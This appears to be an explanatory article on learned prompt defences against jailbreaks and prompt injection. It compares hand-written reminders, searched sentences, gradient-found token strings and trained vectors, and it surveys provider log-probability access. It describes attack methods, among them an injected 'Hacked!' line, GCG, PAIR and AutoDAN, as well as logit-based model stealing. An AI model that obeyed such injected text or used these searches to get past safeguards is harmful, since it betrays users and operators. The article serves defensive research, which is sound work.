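# Learned prompt defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and how far people can inspect them

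## What a learned prompt defence is

A learned prompt defence is a piece of input meant to make a large language model harder to misuse. An automatic search composes it, and the model's operator adds it to whatever the model reads. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that continues a text step by step. How it does so depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests, but the training has gaps. Most companies that build products on a model cannot change its weights, but they can change what it reads.

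The simplest way to defend a model through its prompt is to write a sentence asking it to behave responsibly. Researchers have since used search procedures to write the prompt. These try many candidates and keep those that help the model resist attacks while still answering ordinary questions well. The result may be a sentence, a string of near-gibberish, or a few lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word.

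### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

These defences address two threats, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose designers have forbidden it to output "hello world". A user who words a prompt so that the model outputs the phrase anyway has jailbroken it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to correct the grammar of a short text about running a marathon. Someone else has added a line to the text telling the model to print "Hacked!". The injection works if the model prints it.

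Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes injection to the lack of a clear boundary between the two. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the same explanation, noting that no cryptographic mechanism separates them and that the model resolves conflicts between instructions by learned habit.

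People use these terms inconsistently. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes some confusion over "prompt injection", which can also mean instructions that the user types in directly to override the application's. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (overriding a trusted instruction). These categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, making a translation tool write code breaks the application's rules without bypassing the model's safety training. Chen and colleagues use the narrower sense of "prompt injection", in which the user is honest and the attack is in the data.

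A defence against one threat may do little against the other, because the right response differs. The model should refuse a jailbreak, but with the marathon text it should correct the grammar and ignore the added line, since a refusal would fail the user. A component that makes the model refuse harmful requests more readily would do little there, because printing "Hacked!" harms nobody. A component that makes the model ignore instructions found in data does not obviously help against a jailbreak, where the bad instruction appears in the place meant for the user's legitimate ones. Chen and colleagues state that their defence does not apply to jailbreaks.

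### Tokens, probabilities and scores

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. They first replace each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, each list has 4,096 numbers.

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply *y* after an input *x* is the product of these:

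p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose a refusal has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.36 and its log probability is about −1.02. If a sentence added to the prompt raises the first token's probability to 0.9, the log probability rises to about −0.43. A search can rank candidate sentences by this increase without having the model generate a full reply.

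The operator can place the added text in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that users normally cannot edit. The operator can also add the text before the user's query, as a prefix, or after it, as a suffix.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule, and the rules vary between tests. In the marathon test, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply begins with "hacked". In most of their other tests, a second language model judges whether the reply followed the injected instruction. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) matches replies to jailbreaks against lists of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A 5% rate may therefore mean different things in different papers.

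The win rate is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. Researchers use it to measure how much less useful a defence makes the model, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The win rate depends on the reference model and the judge, so the meaningful figure is the change from the same model's score without the defence.

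### A reminder that people wrote

Learned prompt defences have a hand-written predecessor, Self-Reminder, which later work uses as a baseline. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) described it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue that helps a person stick to an intended behaviour. Self-Reminder places the user's query between two short instructions. The first is to answer responsibly, and the second is that the model "should not generate harmful or misleading content". The method requires only the ability to send the model text.

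Xie and colleagues tested the reminder on 580 attacks, made by combining 58 jailbreak prompts with ten malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 67.21% to 19.34% on ChatGPT and from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety, it fell only from 86.69% to 69.62%. They concluded that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned safe behaviour in training.

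The effect on usefulness is less clear. Xie and colleagues found little change on twelve standard language tasks; the largest loss was about four points, on a test of logical inference. Xiong and colleagues later tried a one-sentence version of the reminder on Llama-2-7B-Chat and saw the win rate drop from 81.37% to 64.84%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open model, the win rate barely changed, but the protection was poor, with 48.2% of attacks still succeeding, down from 98.5%. The two teams used different models, so the results need not conflict. Tasks with short, checkable answers may also miss what a judge of open-ended replies would notice. Xie and colleagues observed that the reminder led ChatGPT to pad its replies with remarks about its responsibility as an AI.

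The same paper also describes a learned reminder. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and revise candidate reminders, guided by results on a separate set of attacks. The resulting reminder substantially lowered the attack success rate.

### Three forms of learned component

The learned component is the part of the input that the search or training run produced, and it can be a readable sentence. Xiong and colleagues made their Defensive Prompt Patch with a search that rewrites and recombines sentences. One resulting prompt contains the instruction to "stay alert, Llama-2, and avoid producing harmful or misleading content", which is close to what Xie and colleagues had written by hand.

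It can also be a token string, a sequence of ordinary vocabulary tokens that can look like word fragments and punctuation in no grammatical order. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) search for a suffix of "trigger tokens" that makes a harmless reply likely even after a jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues judged this suffix "highly uninterpretable" based on its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

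A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that go into the model where word embeddings would go and need not match any token in its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' DefensiveTokens are five such vectors, about 20,000 numbers in all for a model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The absolute values in one vector add up to 4,332 on average, against 34 for an ordinary token of that model, so the vectors lie far from the embeddings of anything a person could type.

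Position matters for all three forms, but the evidence does not favour one place. Xie and colleagues got better protection from a prefix alone than from a suffix alone, and the best from using both. Xiong and colleagues found suffixes more effective than prefixes for their learned sentences. An attack tailored to the defence had an average success rate of 57% with prefixes and 15% with suffixes. When Chen and colleagues moved their five vectors from the start of the input to the end, no attack in the test succeeded, but the win rate fell from 28.53% to 5.08%. These experiments used different models, attacks and components, so a rule drawn from one may not hold in another.

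### Readable, explained, auditable

A defence in plain English is readable, but it may not be explained or auditable. A component is readable if a person can read it as language. It is explained if tests have shown why it changes the model's behaviour. It is auditable if an outsider, with the access available, can check what the component is, how its developers made it and what it does.

The best sentence that Xiong and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat shows how far apart the first two can be. It reads, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." Anyone can read it, but it doesn't mention safety, harm or refusal, and taken literally it asks for a fuller answer. Yet with this sentence after every query, the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak fell from 51.5% to 3.8%, while the win rate rose slightly, from 81.37% to 82.98%.

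A request for thoroughness might make a model refuse more attacks because the words "former user's question" direct the model back to the underlying request, or because almost any polite sentence placed after an attack would disrupt the attack. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would help to tell these apart. Xiong and colleagues remark that the sentence asking for thoroughness "acts like a gentle reminder", but this is an interpretation that the wording does little to support. They also ran the search from two other starting points. One run ended in the "stay alert" sentence and the other in advice to examine "the past rules" and ignore harmful ones. The attack success rates were 2.5% and 4.3%. Three sentences with quite different meanings gave similar protection, so the literal meaning of any one of them may not fully explain its effect.

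Hand-written text has the same problem to a lesser degree. The Self-Reminder's text describes the behaviour it produces, but Xie and colleagues found that a praising tone worked slightly better than a plain reminder. They acknowledged that the question of how the model reasons, with or without the reminder, "remains open".

Whether outsiders can audit a component depends largely on what its owner discloses. A company could keep a readable sentence in a hidden system prompt, and no outsider could confirm its wording or origin. Unreadable vectors can be easier to check if the developer publishes them with the training code and the model's weights are public. Training a set of DefensiveTokens takes about an hour on four data-centre processors, so an outsider with that equipment could repeat the work. The new vectors would probably not match the published ones, so an auditor would have to compare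 how the model behaves with each set. Behaviour can also vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained five sets for one model, and the attack success rates on one large test ranged from 1.47% to 4.22%.

### What "prompt-level" means

Researchers often call these methods prompt-level or prompt-based defences, but they disagree about what the name implies. In the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), Yi, Liu and colleagues reserve "prompt-level" for settings where the defender can see neither the model's weights nor its output logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, and so can change only the prompt. Yet they include the suffix of Zhou and colleagues in this category, while describing its search as based on gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the model's output probabilities, and computing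 one requires the weights. They also include a safety prompt by Zheng and colleagues, whose search steers the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless queries in chosen directions, which also requires access to the model's internals.

The developers also label their methods loosely. Zhou and colleagues say that they work at the "prompt level", but they use gradients to choose the tokens. Xiong and colleagues call their method prompt-based and say that such defences need little knowledge of the model, but they score every candidate by the log probability of a refusal.

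Elsewhere in the survey, Yi and colleagues instead classify defences by whether they modify the protected model. This definition is more useful. Under it, a prompt-level defence changes what the model reads but not its weights, however much access to the model the search for that defence required. The survey does not apply this definition consistently either, since one of the defences it lists as prompt-level relies on fine-tuning the model to respond to a secret phrase in the system prompt.

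Much of the confusion comes from treating the search for a component and its later use as one step. They can require very different access:

| Defence | What finding it took | What using it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Reminder, hand-written | People wrote it | Sending text |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Log probabilities | Sending text |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | Gradients and log probabilities | Sending text |
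| DefensiveTokens | Gradients | A model that accepts the vectors as input |

Zhou and colleagues tested their suffix on GPT-4, whose weights are not public, and reported an attack success rate of 6% on a standard set of jailbreaks. Anyone who can send text to a model can deploy the suffix, although finding it required another model's weights. Learned vectors are harder to deploy because a customer who can send only text cannot submit them. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that the provider train the vectors and add them to the model's vocabulary as special tokens, which each customer can include or leave out.

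## Finding out what access the model provider gives

Finding a component and using it can require different access, so a team planning a learned prompt defence has to check what each requires. The team may search for the component on a model it runs itself, then paste the result into a service another company runs.

Most companies use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and get replies. The team's options depend on what the provider accepts in a request and what it returns in a reply.

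### Grades of access

Having the model's weights gives the fullest access. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and compute gradients to find changes to the component that are likely to help. Robust Prompt Optimization and a related method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), use gradients to choose tokens, and DefensiveTokens uses them to adjust the learned vectors directly. This takes a lot of computation because every step carries the gradient back through the whole model. According to Chen and colleagues, DefensiveTokens needs about as much computation as fine-tuning the model.

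With score access, the next grade down, the team supplies an input and any reply it chooses, and gets the log probability that the model assigns to that reply, even if the model would never have written it. These scores show how good a candidate prompt is but not how to improve it, so the search has to propose new candidates by other means. Defensive Prompt Patch works this way. Xiong and colleagues mark it as a gradient-based search in their comparison of defences, but the algorithm they describe needs no gradient, because it scores candidates, swaps in synonyms and has a language model rewrite sentences.

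Some services return log probabilities only for the tokens the model generated, often with a few likely alternatives at each position. These are enough for a rough search that tracks how likely the model is to open with a refusal.

With text-only access, the team can only send prompts and read the replies. It can still search for a better prompt if it has a way to judge the replies. Chen and colleagues note that methods for improving a written prompt generally need only text access, because a language model can act as the judge. In an early example, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 revise the reminder.

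Whether a service accepts vectors as input is separate from what it returns. A provider could accept vectors and return only text. A customer could then use learned vectors but would have no gradients to train them with. Another provider could return detailed probabilities but accept only text.

### A worked refusal score

Suppose a team wants the model to answer one jailbreak prompt with "I cannot help" and is comparing two candidate sentences, A and B, each placed after the jailbreak. The example uses invented numbers and treats each word as one token.

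| Token of the refusal | Probability with A | Log probability with A | Probability with B | Log probability with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| cannot | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| help | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole refusal | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.432 | −0.84 |

Each probability is the chance of that token given that the model has already written the tokens above it. The log probabilities add up to −2.41 with A and −0.84 with B. B's total is higher (closer to zero), so the team keeps B. In practice, the team would repeat the calculation over many jailbreaks and compare the averages.

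The sentence with the best refusal score may also make ordinary answers worse. Xiong and colleagues therefore compute a second score, the log probability of a normal answer to a harmless question with the candidate sentence attached, and rank candidates by a weighted sum of the two. Suppose this helpfulness score is −2.00 for A and −4.00 for B. With equal weights of 1, A ranks higher, with a total of −4.41 against −4.84 for B. If the team halves the weight on helpfulness, B ranks higher, with −2.84 against −3.41 for A. Someone has to choose the weights, because the scores don't determine how much usefulness the team should give up for safety.

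### Why probabilities for generated tokens fall short

Both scores require the probability of a text that the team chose in advance. An API that reports only on generated tokens gives probabilities for what the model wrote, which may be a different text. With sentence A, the model opens with "I" only one time in five. If it writes "Sure, here is" instead, the API returns log probabilities for those tokens and the most likely alternatives at each position.

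If "I" is among the alternatives at the first position, the team can read off its log probability, −1.61. But the alternatives at the second position are words that might follow "Sure". The refusal score also needs the probability of "cannot" after "I", which the model never computed because its response began with "Sure". If "I" is too unlikely to make the list of alternatives, the first number is missing too.

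The team could use only the first token. In the example this would pick the right sentence, since about 70% of the gap between A and B comes from "I". But a model can also start a harmful answer with "I", as in "I can help with that", so a search that rewards only the first token may reward compliance.

If an API let the team write the start of the reply, the team could measure the probability of a chosen reply one token at a time. It would supply "I", read the probability of "cannot" from the list of alternatives, then supply "I cannot" and continue. This would take one request per token. OpenAI's Responses API accepts messages labelled as the assistant's, but its reference page, *Create a model response*, describes them as presumed output from earlier interactions. The model may therefore treat the supplied words as a finished turn.

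Some APIs also let customers add a bias to the raw score of a chosen token, which can force the model to write it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions API, describes such a setting but does not state whether the reported log probabilities include the bias. If they do, a forced token will appear almost certain, whatever its probability without the bias.

Models that reason before they answer add a further difficulty. Such a model first writes a stretch of reasoning *r*, and the probability of its answer *y* depends on that reasoning as well as on the input *x*. The probability of the answer given the input alone is a sum over every possible stretch of reasoning:

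p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model notices the jailbreak in 70% of its reasoning runs and then refuses with probability 0.95, and that otherwise it refuses with probability 0.05. The overall probability of refusal is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, but a single run would show either 0.95 or 0.05. Even someone with the weights would have to sample many runs to estimate the overall probability. A score that was exact and quick to compute for the chat models of 2024 therefore becomes slow and noisy for a reasoning model.

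### What providers offered in late 2026

On 26 November 2026, OpenAI's reference page for Chat Completions included a setting that returns log probabilities for output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. The Responses API had an equivalent setting in October. Neither setting gives score access, because both return log probabilities only for the model's output.

OpenAI also withholds these numbers for much of its newest range. Its guide *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is set to "none". That option is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that appears in the example on the Chat Completions page.

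A team could therefore collect log probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off. But if the finished product runs the model with reasoning on, those results come from a mode that customers never use, and the team would have to test again with reasoning on.

The documented settings do not always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four GPT-5 models through the Responses API, and all four returned log probabilities for the tokens they wrote. When the user asked for two or more alternative tokens per position, GPT-5.1 returned them, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave server errors. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from its smaller version. These are customers' tests, and the errors may have been temporary.

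Anthropic lets customers send its Claude models requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of 24 November 2026 this service ignores requests for log probabilities and token biases, and the log probability field in its replies is always empty. It ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error, so a program that asks for log probabilities gets a reply that otherwise looks normal. The page documents only this service, and Anthropic's native API could differ.

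Google offered log probabilities and then withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. By late April 2026, developers were reporting errors in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One developer quoted a message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support the feature, which had worked until that day.

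By late August a developer posting as J_Kvt had asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. An unattributed reply said this was working as intended ("WAI") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Reports differ on the older Gemini 2.5. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities, but a developer in the April thread had reported that they stopped working for 2.5 too.

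On 10 September 2026, Google's general documentation page, *Generate content with the Gemini API*, still described a setting for the log probabilities of the tokens the model chose, with 1 to 20 alternatives at each step. Someone who read only that page could plan a search whose requests a Gemini 3 model would reject. The forum reply is weaker evidence than a notice from Google would be, but it matches the error message the developer quoted in April.

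All three companies let API customers write the system prompt. OpenAI states that system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's, and Google has a separate field for system instructions. Anthropic's compatibility service moves all the system messages in a conversation to the front. If a customer takes a defence that was learned as a suffix and sends it as a system message after the user's query, the service will turn it into a prefix. The tests in the previous section showed how much position can change the protection. The customer can avoid this by adding the suffix to the end of the user's message.

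None of the three companies documents a field for learned vectors in these request formats. The formats accept text and, depending on the service, images, audio or other files. A customer could not submit DefensiveTokens through these APIs, even if the tokens were trained on the model the API serves.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give much fuller access, though the software that serves them may hide some of it. Text Generation Inference (TGI), a server program from Hugging Face, reports log probabilities for output tokens. According to a post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, adding these up gives the log probability of the whole sequence, though only for a sequence the model generated. By 2025, vLLM, another widely used server program, had added an option to report log probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which can include a refusal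 that the team has written there, and an option to accept vectors as input. Someone who holds the weights can also bypass the server and compute the score in a few lines of code.

Support varies by model and setting, so a team should send a test request to the exact model it plans to defend, with the reasoning setting it plans to use. It should check that the log-probability field contains numbers, because Anthropic's service raises no error when it leaves the field empty. It should repeat the test before each new search, because the developers who lost access to Gemini's log probabilities in April had no warning in their own code.

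### Why providers hold probabilities back

Detailed probabilities can reveal parts of a model that its owner wants to keep secret. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the internal list has only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. If the internal list had three numbers, every list of scores would be a combination of the same three basic lists.

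An outsider who collects enough score lists can count these independent ways to learn the length of the internal list, which indicates the model's size. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this works on commercial APIs. They used token biases to rebuild full score lists from the partial probabilities that the APIs returned. For under $20, they recovered the final table of weights of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently reached similar results that year in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and estimated the length of the internal list in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

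These methods recover only one layer of a model, but probabilities have other uses that a provider may dislike. A competitor can train a copy more efficiently on probabilities than on text alone, and an attacker can use them to search for jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues adapted their search from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts, so that it raises the probability of a refusal instead of a harmful reply. A provider that offered probabilities to defenders would therefore be offering attackers the same tool.

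These concerns may not explain the limits of 2026. Neither OpenAI's GPT-6 guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. OpenAI still returns log probabilities from three GPT-6 models when reasoning is off, which would be odd if secrecy about the final layer were its only motive. It also withdraws temperature, which controls how random the output is, under the same conditions as log probabilities. This suggests that the limits are partly due to how OpenAI runs reasoning models.

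### Working without the missing access

When a closed model doesn't give the access needed to learn a component, the most common workaround is to learn it on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Zhou and colleagues tested their suffix on GPT-4 this way. The method suits sentences and token strings, but they may protect the closed model less well because the search fitted them to a different model. Models from different developers also split text into tokens differently, so the closed model may split a pasted token string into a different sequence from the one the search found. Learned vectors don't transfer this way, because each model has its own embeddings and the vectors may not even have the same length.

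A team can instead search on the closed model itself and replace the score with a judge's verdict. The team tests each candidate sentence against a set of attacks, and a person or a second language model marks each reply as a refusal or not. This measures refusals more directly than the probability of one fixed refusal does, and it works on reasoning models. But each reply yields only a yes or a no, so small improvements are hard to see.

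Suppose one sentence truly leads to refusals on 90% of attacks and another on 93%. With 100 separate attacks for each sentence, the measured difference would have a standard error of about four percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. The team would need about 700 attacks per sentence for the difference to reach two standard errors. Anthropic's compatibility service returns one reply per request, so comparing two sentences would take about 1,400 requests, not counting the judging. With log probabilities, the team could detect a rise in the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, when almost no reply would yet be a refusal.

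Finally, the team can ask the provider to supply the component, as Chen and colleagues propose for DefensiveTokens. They expect the provider's infrastructure to need no changes, since it can process requests with and without the vectors in the same batch. The team gains a defence it could not have trained on its own, but has to accept the provider's choices about which attacks to train against and how much usefulness to give up.

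The table sets out the least access that each method needs, and what a customer can do when a hosted model returns only text.

| Method | Access for learning | Access for use | With a text-only hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Reminder, hand-written | None | Sending text | Write it and test it directly |
| Reminder revised by a language model | Text-only access and a judge | Sending text | Learn it on the hosted model |
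| Defensive Prompt Patch | Score access | Sending text | Learn it on an open model and transfer it |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | Gradient access | Sending text | Learn it on an open model and transfer it |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Gradient access | Sending text | Learn it on an open model and transfer it |
| DefensiveTokens | Gradient access | Vector input, or special tokens that the provider has added | Ask the provider to supply them |

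## Learning a token string with gradients

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) both use the search procedure from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG finds a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to start a harmful reply. When the target is a refusal instead, the same procedure finds a string that defends the model.

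Zhou and colleagues presented RPO at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Mo, Wang and colleagues described PAT in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024). The methods differ mainly in the attacks they train against and in whether the search also preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests.

### How gradients choose tokens

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a search over tokens has to replace one vocabulary entry with another. GCG gets round this by writing the token at each position as a long list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient *g* then has a number for every token that could take that position, and the difference between two of these numbers estimates the effect of a swap:

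loss(new token) − loss(current token) ≈ g(new token) − g(current token)

The loss is the negative log probability of the target reply, so a lower loss means a more likely reply. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so for a 20-token string, one gradient calculation gives estimates of how the loss would change for each of about 640,000 single-token swaps.

The estimates are rough because replacing a whole token is a large change, so the search uses them only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It picks swaps from the shortlists at random, runs the model on each resulting string to measure the actual loss, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, tested swaps at only one position at a time. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute GCG's higher success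 as an attack to considering all positions at once.

Suppose the third token of a short suffix is "lamp", and the gradient gives a shortlist of three tokens that could replace it. The numbers below are invented and cover one jailbreak and one ordinary question.

| Token in third position | Estimated change in refusal loss | Measured refusal loss | Measured loss on the ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
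| lamp (current) | n/a | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| river | −0.90 | 2.60 | 1.10 |
| :: | −0.60 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Note | −0.30 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The token "river" has the best estimate but raises the refusal loss. The double colon lowers the loss most, raising the probability of the refusal from about 9% to 22%. RPO scores tokens only by the refusal loss, so it would select the double colon. But this token also cuts the probability of the ordinary answer from about 37% to 11%.

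PAT takes a weighted average of the two losses. With equal weights, the averages are 1.70 for "lamp", 1.85 for "river", 1.85 for the double colon and 1.50 for "Note", so PAT would choose "Note".

Both published algorithms compare the candidates only with one another, so if every candidate had been worse than "lamp", the search would still have adopted the least bad one.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

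RPO looks for a suffix that holds up against whichever attack works best on it. Let *x* be a harmful instruction, *a* an attack from a set *A*, and *d* the defensive suffix. With the suffix written out, the objective of Zhou and colleagues has two parts:

a* = the attack in A that minimises −log p(harmful reply | x, a, d)

d* = the suffix that minimises −log p(refusal | x, a*, d)

In the first line, the attacker picks the attack most likely to produce the harmful reply, given the current suffix. In the second, the defender picks the suffix that makes a refusal most likely under that attack. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective because the defender prepares for the worst case. Both lines are minimisations because each side has its own loss.

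The best attack changes whenever the suffix changes, so the search alternates between them:

1. It starts with 25 instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and attaches a 20-token suffix to each.
2. Every 50 rounds, it tries three kinds of jailbreak on each instruction with the current suffix in place. For each instruction it keeps the jailbreak that makes the harmful reply most likely.
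3. In every round, it uses the gradient of the refusal loss, summed over the instructions, to shortlist 256 tokens for each position.
4. It measures the loss of 64 candidate suffixes and adopts the best.
5. After 500 rounds, it stops and returns the current suffix.

The three kinds of jailbreak are GCG strings, hand-written prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target model's replies. The search makes new GCG and PAIR attacks against each version of the suffix it tests, but the hand-written prompts stay the same. Making new attacks takes a lot of computation, so the search does it only about ten times in a run.

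The search stops when its budget runs out, even if the suffix is still improving, and the last suffix may not be the best it found. A team could save the suffix every 50 rounds and choose among the saved copies by testing them on attacks not used in the search.

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using one data-centre processor for a few hours. They found that it took about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG attack string, and suggest that the model's existing tendency to refuse makes the defender's job easier.

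The paper also offers proofs that optimising this objective improves robustness, but the proofs support less than the paper claims, so the experiments are better evidence. One result gives an upper bound of exp(−2nε²) on the probability that the benefit on *n* training instructions exceeds the benefit on new instructions of the same kind by at least ε. With 25 instructions and a gap of 20 percentage points, the bound is exp(−2), or about 14%, which is a loose guarantee. Another result covers attacks absent from training. The paper warns that protection may weaken if such an attack is stronger than the training attacks, but the printed formula adds a term that grows with the probability of a stronger attack. Taken literally, the formula implies more protection against stronger attacks.

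### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT trains an attack string and a defence string together. The prompt consists of a 15-token defence string, a harmful request and a 20-token attack string, in that order. In each of 100 rounds, the search changes the attack string to make the harmful reply more likely, then changes the defence string to make a refusal more likely. Both updates use the GCG procedure, with 256 shortlisted tokens per position and 512 candidates. When the search ends, the developer discards the attack string and puts the defence string in front of every user's prompt.

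The defence string also has to preserve ordinary answers. Mo and colleagues minimise

α × L(ordinary answer) + (1 − α) × L(refusal)

where each *L* is the negative log probability of the reply in brackets, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary answers count. The first loss has no attack string in it, just the defence string followed by a harmless question.

Mo and colleagues used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions that people typed into the Bing search engine. To get target refusals, they gave a model the harmful requests without any attack and recorded its replies. This gives usable targets only if the model refuses those requests.

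PAT's attacker is narrower than RPO's. It uses one string for all 25 requests and improves it only with GCG, whereas RPO chooses among three kinds of jailbreak for each request. Zhou and colleagues argued that training only on GCG may limit how well PAT carries over to other attacks.

### The original results

These results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024, but they still show how much the outcome depends on the test.

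Zhou and colleagues tested RPO on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, and had a language model judge the replies. The suffix stopped every GCG attack on all six models. It cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B and from 68% to 4% on a Qwen model. It was weakest against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna, where the rate fell only from 79% to 70%, even though the suffix was trained on jailbreaks of this type. Having another model rephrase the user's prompt brought that rate down to 15%.

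RPO reduced attack success much less on HarmBench, a broader benchmark of 400 behaviours. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B and from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unfamiliar attacks and to unfamiliar behaviours such as copyright infringement. Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain the difference, because RPO was trained against PAIR, yet PAIR's results on GPT-4 also differed sharply between the benchmarks, as the next part shows.

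Mo and colleagues tested PAT against five attacks, with a separate string for each model. The attacks' average success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Four of the five were types that PAT had not trained against: AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP (a branching relative of PAIR), and ICA, which shows the model examples of harmful requests with compliant answers.

Mo and colleagues counted a GCG, AutoDAN or ICA attack as successful unless the reply contained a phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "Hello". A nonsensical reply could therefore count as a successful attack, and a harmful reply that opened with "Hello" could count as a failed one. For PAIR and TAP, they used GPT-4 as a judge and counted an attack as successful only if it rated the reply 10 out of 10 for harm, so partial compliance counted as a successful defence.

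One of their baselines is also doubtful. The text they list for Self-Reminder tells the model to put safety above helpfulness, but Xiong and colleagues attribute that wording to a different defence, Goal Prioritization. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate with this baseline is exactly the same as with no defence for all five attacks. Even a useless prompt would normally change a few replies, so the figures may reflect an error in the test.

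Both teams measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. RPO lowered Vicuna-13B's MT-Bench score from 6.57 to 5.96 and Llama-2-7B's from 6.18 to 6.05, with almost no change on MMLU. PAT slightly raised the MT-Bench scores of both its models and lowered MMLU by 0.3 points.

Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals with RPO, although its search uses no harmless questions. They found that the model sometimes mentioned the suffix in its reply, mostly when the user's prompt was short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer queries, since strong attacks tend to be long. This would leave the model without the suffix's protection against short attacks.

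### Transfer between models

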